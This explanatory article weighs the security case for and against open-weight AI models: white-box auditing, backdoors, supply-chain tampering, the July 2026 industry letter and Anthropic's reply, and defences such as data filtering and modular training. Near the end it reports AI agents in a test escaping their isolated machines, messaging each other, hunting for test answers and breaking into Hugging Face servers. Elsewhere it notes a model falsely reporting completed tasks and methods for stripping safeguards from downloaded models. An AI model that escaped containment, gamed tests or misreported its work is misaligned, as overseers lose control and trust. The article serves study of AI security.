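# Security arguments for and against open-weight AI models: inspection, single points of failure and backdoors

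## What open weights are and what the security dispute is about

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are published. A closed model's weights stay with its developer or with hosts the developer has chosen, and everyone else uses the model through an app or a programming interface. People have argued for years about whether publishing the weights of capable models makes the world more or less secure. In July 2026 the argument became a public quarrel, with a large part of the US technology industry on one side and Anthropic, a leading AI company, on the other.

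### Weights, training and release

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the model produces outputs for a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever an output is off. The result is a long file of numbers that determines how the model turns input into output. No programmer wrote those numbers, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what the model will do, which is a major reason people disagree about the security of open weights.

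According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science of general-purpose AI, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and it costs far less. Developers use it to make a model good at a particular job and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training is one kind of safeguard, along with filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of use. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and can train it to stop refusing. A model that others build on is a base model, and a model they make from it by further training, merging or compression is a derivative model.

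Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the July quarrel, gives a sense of scale. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which come to 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Anyone may download that. Running it is another matter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the people best placed to misuse them are well-resourced ones. (Their framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open-weight models.)

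AI models range from closed to fully open. Some closed developers offer only an app, while others let programs call the model or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight, which means that their developers release the weights for download but not the training data. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, did, although its licence restricts some uses. People often loosely call both kinds "open source", but Llama does not meet the usual standard for open-source software because its licence is restrictive and Meta publishes no training code. The difference matters for security because weights, like a compiled program without its source code, contain no readable record of how they were made. If a developer publishes only the weights, someone who suspects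 that it slipped something into the training data cannot inspect that data.

A developer can also release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights, and people download the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A hosting site can remove a model, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Supporters see this as a strength because no single company can control who uses the model or how, as Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

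### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets the tester read the weights and the model's internal activity, alter the model, and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input or the weights would shift the output. A model's inspectability is how much outsiders can learn about what it does, and why, from the access they have.

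In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare what each kind of access lets a tester do. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs to try, and there are so many possible inputs that rare failures go unnoticed. The tester also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. White-box access lets a tester use gradients to search for inputs that break the model, look for the internal mechanism behind a bad output, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has harmful abilities that it does not ordinarily show. The paper classes access to training data, methods, documentation and the developer's own test results separately, as outside-the-box access.

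One advantage of black-box testing, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, is that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. This matters when a product combines a model with filters, because people use the whole system.

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access but does not give them the training data. A closed developer could give chosen auditors both without publishing anything, so what outsiders can detect in a closed model depends partly on the access its developer allows. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. As of January 2024, they knew of no outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation.

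### Four adversaries

A claim that open weights are more secure or less secure means little without a specified adversary. The arguments involve at least four different adversaries.

The most familiar case is an outsider attacking a model that someone else has deployed, for instance by wording a request so that a company's chatbot leaks data. If the model is closed, the attacker can't see its internals, and the provider can monitor and block the account. Open weights let the attacker develop the attack on a private copy, using gradients, for as long as it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. An outsider who only wants harmful help can simply download a model and fine-tune away its refusals. Some models now resist thousands of steps of such training, but Casper and colleagues estimate that even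 that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A dishonest developer is a different problem, because it can put the harm in the model before anyone else touches it, perhaps as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This can happen with open or closed models, but users of a closed service are less likely to notice and must trust the developer again each time the model changes. Suspicion of foreign developers has already reached Congress. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that two House committee chairmen urged in November 2026 that federal systems exclude Chinese models.

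Another adversary takes an honest developer's model, alters it and passes it on. Open release creates this adversary, who has few opportunities when the weights never leave the developer. Open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions, and Casper and colleagues warn that any single actor along the way can introduce harmful behaviour. The defence is provenance, a record of who made a model, from what data and earlier models, and what anyone has changed since. Without that record, a user can end up with a compromised copy even when the original developer is honest and the weights are fully readable.

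The last adversary is an insider or thief at a closed company. A thief who copies the weights can remove the safeguards from a model that is, on average, more capable than the open ones, and faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that a company does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. An insider might also tamper with the weights instead of stealing them, and every customer would then get the altered model at once. Publishing the weights removes the reason to steal them, but only because the thief can then download them.

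### The letter of 24 July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said that it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials in Washington began to talk of restrictions. A week later a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, among them Google and OpenAI, which had at first held back. Most of the letter is about economics. The security case takes up two paragraphs and comes to four premises:

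1. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Attackers can also breach or misuse them, so keeping weights private is not safe in itself.
2. Concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models creates single points of failure, that is, components whose failure alone stops or compromises everything that depends on them.
3. Openness lets many people examine a model's behaviour, find its vulnerabilities and improve its safeguards, much as happened with open-source software.
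4. Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect, simulate and respond to what they do.

The signatories conclude from these points that governments should not prohibit open weights, and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Brookings, which is not a signatory, makes a similar case in *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, but grants that it is fair to criticize open models for lacking guardrails.

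The letter's signatories also accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control weights once they are released, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. This somewhat weakens the premise about finding and fixing flaws, but only the part about fixing them. A closed provider can replace a faulty model for every customer at once, whereas a repair to an open model works only where the people running copies choose to install it. Open weights also make inspection possible without ensuring that anyone does it. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members undertake to share security tools and research. Google and OpenAI signed the letter but did not join the alliance, as Shivam reported in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*.

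Closed providers can also sell their models to defenders, so the signatories' premise about defenders depends on those providers sometimes failing them when it matters. There is at least one such case. In early July an AI agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a safety test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The attacker was a model acting outside its developer's control, which is not one of the four attackers above. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, whose guardrails failed to identify its work as defensive. It then turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Although this is a single incident, and the account comes from a company whose business is hosting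 open models, it fits the premise.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the website of Anthropic. The parts that bear on the letter are these:

1. Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Forbidding US businesses to use them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.
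2. The signatories are right that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition (at least for some uses) and give customers more control.
3. Open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and broad access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The opposite is at least as likely.
4. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable ones should be exempt.

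Amodei uses biology as an example of attackers gaining more than defenders. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending a population against it takes years even when everything goes well. The signatories were writing about cybersecurity when they said that defenders need comparable models, so both claims could be true. The disagreement over safeguards is more direct. The signatories say without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability and let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, but they say only that openness "may" be a path to safety. Amodei answers that rigorous testing before release should settle such questions, and that nobody should assume the result in advance.

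Amodei regards open weights as potentially riskier than closed ones because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. But Amodei's main worry in the statement is that an authoritarian government could build the strongest models, a danger that is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Amodei therefore also proposes tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The statement does not address single points of failure. The requirement that closed models pass tests too is a partial answer to the problem of failures that outsiders cannot detect.

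The demand to test both kinds of model is even-handed in principle, but the tests would have to differ. A test of a closed model covers a service whose filters the developer controls and whose faults it can fix later, while a test of an open model has to cover whatever anyone who downloads it could turn it into. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it adversarially.

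Both sides have money at stake. Wider use of open models helps firms like Nvidia sell more chips, as Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the White House adviser David Sacks and others have accused it of using safety to protect that business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

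### The questions of fact

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in an older explainer that people unsure about the effects of open models tend to rely on whichever benefits or risks they already care about. Some of the July dispute is like that, but much of it is about facts that people could in principle establish.

How much more do outsiders discover with the weights in hand than through a service, and how much of the difference could closed developers make up by letting auditors in? When somebody does find a flaw in an open model, how many of the copies in use ever receive the repair? Do defenders gain more than attackers when both have the same model? (The answer is probably not the same for computer networks as for viruses, so a general answer may not exist.)

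Tse and colleagues credit open weights with reducing dependence on any single point of failure, but they also warn that when many applications are built on a few open base models, one unresolved flaw can make those applications fail together. Which danger is greater depends on how many truly independent models people use and how quickly they can fix each kind of failure.

Finally, can someone who has all the weights find behaviour that somebody deliberately hid? If not, publishing the weights gives much less protection against a dishonest developer or redistributor than the comparison with open-source software suggests.

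## What outsiders can learn by inspecting the weights

The idea that published weights make AI more secure through inspection rests on three premises:

1. Publication lets more people examine a model.
2. Examining the weights reveals flaws that outsiders would otherwise miss.
3. People who find flaws report them.

The signatories of the July letter borrowed this argument from open-source software, where the record is mixed. Weights are also much harder to inspect than code.

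### The software precedent

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An enemy will sooner or later capture some equipment or bribe a member of staff, and a short key is far easier to change than a whole system. Most civilian cryptography still follows Kerckhoffs's principle. It supports open weights less than one might expect, because it is a reason to design systems that can survive publication, not a reason to think that publishing a weak system strengthens it. A model whose refusals anyone can train away for tens of dollars does not survive publication in this sense. The principle is awkward for closed developers too, because their security depends partly on keeping an enormous file secret, and they can't change that file like a key if it leaks.

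The more familiar argument comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wanted to explain why Linux had so few bugs even though a loose crowd of volunteers was writing it. His answer, in *Release Early, Release Often*, is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Each new user puts different demands on a program and brings different tools, so a bug that baffles one person may be obvious to another. Raymond adds that Linux's contributors were self-selected people who cared enough to learn how the software worked and could produce a plausible fix. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, told Raymond that finding a problem is harder than understanding it, and that different people usually do the two jobs.

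There is some evidence for this. Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson found in 2020 that Google's most popular open projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its less popular ones. But the software engineer Robert Glass argued in 2003 that reviewers beyond the first two to four find far fewer bugs.

Heartbleed is the standard counterexample to the claim that public code is safer because anyone can inspect it. It was a bug in OpenSSL, a public code library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. One OpenSSL feature let a computer send a server a short message, state its length and get the same message back. The code did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys. One of OpenSSL's four core developers reviewed the code and missed the mistake,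 which was released in March 2012 and not fixed until April 2014. By then about 17% of the web's secure servers were vulnerable. Anyone could have read the faulty lines in those two years, but the project had one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations. A Google engineer and a Finnish security firm eventually found the bug independently at about the same time, which suggests that it was not hard to find once skilled people looked.

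Nobody knows whether someone else had found the bug earlier and kept quiet. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known about it and exploited it, which the agency denied. Whether or not the report was accurate, the premise that people report the flaws they find depends on their motives for looking.

The xz case of 2024 went better, with a good deal of luck. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, and then added a backdoor to it. (In ordinary software, a backdoor is a hidden way in for an attacker.) The engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that a failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new version and 0.299 seconds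 without it. Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to the malicious code before most Linux distributions had included it in their finished releases.

Reading the public source would probably not have exposed the attack. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release files, and the rest was in the source repository, disguised as compressed test data. Ken Thompson had shown decades earlier, with a tampered compiler, that clean source does not guarantee a clean program. Freund started from odd behaviour, as a black-box tester would, but he could trace the half-second delay to its cause because he was able to take the program apart.

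### Why weights are harder to read than code

Freund could point to the line that launched the attack, and OpenSSL's developers could repair Heartbleed with a short check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its real one. A language model has no comparable line to find or fix. A single weight may play some part in answers about cooking, tax law and chemistry, so nobody can work out a rule by looking at it.

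Even a compiled program without its source code is easier to read than a model's weights. Each machine instruction has a defined effect, and a patient engineer can work out what a sequence of them does. Engineers also know what a program like OpenSSL should do, so they can recognise when it does something else. Nobody knows what value a given weight should have, and there is no correct version to compare it with, though an earlier release of the same model may sometimes serve.

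Inspecting weights means running experiments on them. Millions of people can download a model, but only those with suitable hardware and some research skill can usefully examine it. CSET notes that many people lack the computing power for rigorous work on open models, and that having only the weights may limit how well they can assess what a model can do.

### What the weights add to queries

Gradients are the clearest advantage, and a worked example gives an idea of its size. A language model first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. Suppose that an input has 20 tokens and the model uses 4,096 numbers for each, which makes 81,920 numbers in all. An auditor wants to know how to change the input so that the model becomes more likely to give some forbidden answer. Let $L$ be a score for how unlikely that answer is. Without the weights, the auditor can estimate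 the effect of the $i$-th number by nudging it up and down by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ means "change the $i$-th number only". Each estimate takes two queries, so the full gradient takes 163,840 queries, or about 45 hours at one query a second. With the weights, the auditor runs the model once forwards and once backwards. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first and yields all 81,920 slopes together, using roughly as much compute as a few ordinary queries. One gradient is rarely enough. A search of 500 steps needs 500 backward passes with the weights, or about 82 million queries without them.

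The comparison overstates what black-box testing can do in one respect, because a chat service accepts text rather than lists of numbers and may return no score, so the auditor could not run those queries at all. It also understates black-box testing, since no sensible tester would nudge the numbers one at a time. A tester could change many at random and accept a rougher estimate, or have a second model write promising prompts. Casper and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on audits, grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They also point out that gradient searches tend to produce strings that look like gibberish to people, which a human tester would almost never try. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on an open model and then sending the resulting text to the closed ones.

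A model's activations, the numbers its units pass on while it processes an input, are a second source of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing for sycophancy, who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Queries may show no sign of this, but they can't rule it out. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the activations don't contain that information, the model can't be acting on it, but a poor probe may also miss information that is there. Auditors can also change the activations and see whether the output changes, which tests for causation and not just correlation.

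A downloaded model also stays the same, so two laboratories can run the same experiment on the same weights years apart. The combative flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* contrasts this with closed services, whose providers can swap the weights at will. Altering an open model's file changes its digital fingerprint, so users who check the fingerprint will notice.

### What auditors have found in open models

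Bias testing offers a direct comparison of the two kinds of access. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, asked open models to make simulated decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical diagnoses. Their black-box test changed a person's gender or race in the text, directly or through cues such as names and dialect, and compared the answers. Their white-box test left the text neutral and changed the concept inside the model. They first found a direction $v$ in the activations that corresponds to, say, gender. They then replaced the activations $h$ at one layer with

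$$h' = h - \rho\hat{v} + \lambda v$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the same direction at unit length, $\rho$ is the amount of the concept that the input already carried, and $\lambda$ is the push that they applied, from −1 to 1. The slope of the model's answer against $\lambda$ measures how far its decision depends on the concept.

On 1,000 loan applications, the black-box test showed that the rates at which Llama 3.1 predicted bad credit for men and women differed by less than 1%. The white-box score was 5% higher for men. In the trial task, the only evidence was a transcript of something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream English. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal text, the black-box test showed a gap in conviction rates of under 3%, while the white-box test showed a sensitivity of about 20%. Both tests found little bias in most of the admissions and medical tasks,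 so the white-box method does not find bias everywhere.

A gap between groups and a slope are different quantities, so these figures need careful reading. Cyberey and colleagues also repeated the trial task with race stated explicitly in the text, and with a steering direction taken from different data. A positive score in the table means more convictions for black defendants.

| Model | Text: dialect changed | Text: race stated | Steering: dialect data | Steering: racial-identity data |
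|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Saul-7B's 20% effect falls to under 5% with the second steering direction, so its size is very uncertain. The two directions come from different layers, which probably explains some of the difference. The signs of the effects are more informative. All four models convicted less often when the text stated that the speaker was black, and more often when the researchers pushed the activations towards the same concept. One plausible reading is that the models have learned to be careful when someone mentions race but still hold the association internally. An auditor who only varied the wording could have reached many different conclusions.

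Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to extract more than 1,500 established facts about such subjects from two Qwen3 models, using 90 test questions. Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, they included 73%. Because none of those examples touched on the censored subjects, the facts must have been in the weights already. None of the techniques tested removed every false answer.

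Several of the best methods did not use the weights. One filled the prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. Another dropped the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, and let the model continue a text. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Only people who run the model themselves can be sure of having the second method, because a closed provider can impose the formatting on every request.

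Casademunt and colleagues did not try fine-tuning or steering on the larger models because of their size. They had picked the two Qwen3 models partly because each fits on a single graphics processor. Cyberey and colleagues also studied small models, with seven or eight billion weights. Kimi K3 has more than 300 times as many. Publishing the weights lets more people inspect small models, but for the largest open models many researchers are limited to much the same tests they would run on a closed service.

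*AuditBench* (2026) more directly challenges the value of inspecting a model's internals. Researchers trained a hidden behaviour into each of its test models and trained the models not to disclose it. An AI agent investigates each model with one set of tools at a time and tries to identify the behaviour. The agent did best with tools that helped it question the model from outside. White-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents, but made little difference on models that had learned it from sample conversations. These results count against the claim that serious auditing always needs the weights. However, they measure how well an AI agent uses today's tools, and a better agent or better tools might change the ranking.

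Other experiments look more favourable for inspection. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to disclose a user's gender while its activations carried strong signals for "female". *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that further training on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it, though this has been shown only in controlled settings so far.

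Auditing research also depends on open weights because, to test whether a method works, researchers need models whose secrets they already know. The easiest way to get one is to train a secret into an open model, as researchers did with Gemma and Llama models in the 2025 experiments. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says that it is hard to overstate how beneficial such safety research is, and also mentions some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have deliberately stripped of their safeguards. Casademunt and colleagues tested two of these stripped models in their own research as a way to get past the censorship. Academic auditors publish what they find, but someone who runs the same experiments to plan an attack has no reason to report anything.

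### Private access to closed models

The most serious objection to the inspection argument is that a closed developer can let auditors use all these methods without publishing anything. Casper and colleagues have worked out how this could be done.

A developer could let outside auditors inspect a model without giving them a copy of the weights. One way is to provide an interface that runs the auditors' analyses on the developer's machines. The auditors could build their tests on a mock model to which they have full access, then submit them to be run on the real one. Some harmless-looking results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the developer would have to be able to object to a request, and a third party would have to settle the dispute. Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors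 to nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, like those that bind financial auditors, would cover both arrangements.

Auditors with this kind of access could see more of a model than the public can see of an open-weight one, including the training data. The developer can also lend them its hardware and its fine-tuning set-up, which may have taken weeks or months to get right. The weights are not published, so attackers cannot simply download them.

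But the developer decides whether any of this happens. Casper and colleagues note that without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit auditors' access. They cite Google's 2021 lobbying over the European Union's AI law, in which the company said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Outsiders have still found faults in closed models. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 produced false reports of having completed tasks, a fault that querying the model could reveal. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, partly because it carries fewer risks than stronger access and works the same way on any model.

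Independent inspection matters most when a developer would prefer not to learn about a problem or not to have others learn about it. Casademunt and colleagues studied political censorship in Chinese companies' models, which those companies probably would not have invited them to do. Because the weights were on a public site, the researchers did not need permission. Cyberey and colleagues also did not need the consent of Saul-7B's developers to report that the legal model may rely on race.

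The number of auditors matters because, as Raymond argued, different people bring different tools. A company might admit two or three teams, which could be enough for a well-defined question if Glass was right about code reviewers. That is less likely to be enough when nobody knows what the flaw will look like.

Private audits are weakest on reproducibility, because readers have to trust the report. The censorship and bias researchers both published their code, and anyone who doubts the 20% figure for Saul-7B can download the model and find out why the second steering direction gave such a different answer. A government could make private audits easier to check by requiring developers to keep a frozen copy of each model and let a second team, chosen by someone else, examine it whenever a finding is disputed. For the largest models, which few outsiders can run, an audit under such rules might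 well uncover more than publishing the weights does.

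## Whether openness leads to better defences and working repairs

Finding a flaw in a model improves security only if someone fixes it and the people running the model install the fix. More people can try to fix an open model, but nobody can ensure that the copies in use get the fix.

### From a discovered flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives dangerously wrong drug doses when people word a question in a certain way. If the model is closed, the researcher reports this to the company, which decides whether to act. It might add a filter, train the model further or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Every customer then gets the change at once. But the researcher can check the repair only by asking more questions, and good answers don't show whether the company removed the fault or just trained the model on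 the examples in the report. The fault may also come back with a later update.

If the model is open, a researcher doesn't have to persuade the developer to fix a fault. Any team with suitable hardware can train a corrected version and publish it with the test questions, so that others can check whether the fault is gone and whether the repair has broken anything else. This matters most when the developer doesn't accept that there is a fault, as with the political censorship in some Chinese models.

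However, the old file stays on every computer that has a copy. The developer usually has no list of those computers, and Casper and colleagues note that even researchers struggle to find out where open models have spread and what people do with them. A business that has built a derivative model has to repeat its fine-tuning on the repaired base model and test the result. Somebody who made a derivative as a hobby two years ago probably won't do this.

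Delaying repairs is risky in ordinary software. The security firm CrowdStrike reports that in the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks it saw on flaws with public demonstration code came within 48 hours of release. That figure may not hold for flaws in models, but whoever publishes a flaw in an open model likewise tells attackers what to try on every copy that still has it. The provider of a closed model can repair its service before publishing the flaw.

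Further training may also undo a repair. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a protection called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a harmful subject. They then trained the protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to the subject, and the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a repaired model to its own documents could therefore remove the repair without intending to or noticing.

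How much this matters depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a model gives wrong drug doses, it hurts the people using it, so most of those running it will want the fix, and they can probably handle it much as they handle updates to open-source software. If the model helps people do harm, those people will keep the old version on purpose, and a repair after release does almost nothing to stop them. Any protection against them has to be in the weights from the start and survive attempts to remove it.

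### Defences that outsiders can build and test

The simplest defence is a safety classifier, a second and usually smaller model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. When the classifier's weights are public, a business can put it in front of its own chatbot, study its mistakes and retrain it on its own cases. Casper and colleagues think that releasing such filters alongside open models can be very valuable, but they point out that anyone running the model can leave the filter out. An open classifier can therefore protect a business against misuse by its customers, but it can't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

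O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier much earlier, to help choose a model's training documents. They reasoned that if a model never learns dangerous biology, an attacker has little to recover. They used an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compile a list of keywords from about 24,000 biology documents. Roughly 92% of the main training documents contained too few of these words to be flagged, and were kept. The strict version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it restored flagged documents that a classifier classified as harmless. The classifier was trained on about 198,000 examples, and running it took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

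The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on everything. They tested the models with questions about harmless biology that stands in for knowledge relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model couldn't compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

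More importantly, the filtering was hard to undo. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas earlier protections typically failed within several hundred steps. This is good evidence that a developer can build a lasting safeguard into weights before publishing them, at least for a small model.

The filtered models still used the answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information could do so without the model. That is fair for a small model answering factual questions, but less reassuring for a much stronger one, which might combine information from several papers that its user could not follow.

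The researchers expected that teaching the model false biology would protect it further, but the false documents often raised its score on the test, perhaps by making it more familiar with the subject.

Filtering also produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, which is why Anthropic calls it a blunt instrument. A laboratory that studies viruses may need what the filter removes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Amodei mentioned this modular training in July as a possible way to make open models safer.

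Each layer of their network has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is what enters this part of the layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The modules specialise because of how training treats them. When the model reads a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process it. The algorithm always adjusts the module, but in the main experiment it adjusted the core only half the time. Adjusting the core more often makes the model better at virology and also leaves more of that knowledge behind when the module is gone. A closed provider could switch a module on for customers it has vetted. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the module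 from the file, since anyone could switch on a module that was merely off.

Roland and colleagues measure the result as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict a given kind of text as well as the tested model does. In a trial on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module was on and 0.61 on one whose module was off. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65. Scores stay fairly high without the module because a small model learns to predict stories mostly by learning English, which it still knows. In larger models, trained on real text about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, modular training again came close to filtering, and it needed one training run instead of five.

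The modular model did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while the filtered models scored 0.85 (lower is better). Once a module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb unlabelled text on the same subject, while a filter lets that text through to the whole model. This could matter a great deal because nobody can label the whole web correctly.

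The test of whether attackers could restore the missing knowledge was much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens of retraining text, roughly 600 times fewer. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models. They also don't know what happens when a developer later turns such a model into a chatbot, which might blur the separation.

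Nobody has yet shown that either method works on the strongest models. The modular experiments stop at 5 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary and say it is not yet part of Anthropic's production models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) pursues a similar idea in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each input. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering, but Kimi K3 is about 400 times the size of the models it used. Casper and colleagues cite one trial that found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The cause might be the model's size or a poor filter, but developers publish too little about their filtering for outsiders to tell.

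These projects only partly support the July letter's claim that open models broaden defensive capability. O'Brien and colleagues needed a public collection of training data, which many open-weight developers don't release. Roland and colleagues also trained from scratch on public data, and Anthropic, a closed developer, supplied computing power. Published weights helped in smaller ways. Llama generated the keyword list, and because O'Brien and colleagues released their models, anyone can try to break the safeguard. This evidence supports releasing fully open research models more than it supports publishing the weights of the most capable ones.

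### The Hugging Face incident

The signatories also say that defenders need capable models of their own. Their best example is the break-in at Hugging Face, which both companies involved have since described in detail.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models worked on isolated machines that could reach a service for installing software packages. Agents running on an unreleased research model found flaws in that service. They used it to leave one another messages and then to reach the internet, where they looked for answers to the test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had been publicly exposed. The next day agents exploited two previously unknown flaws in how Hugging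 Face processes datasets, and by 12 July they controlled machines in several of its server clusters.

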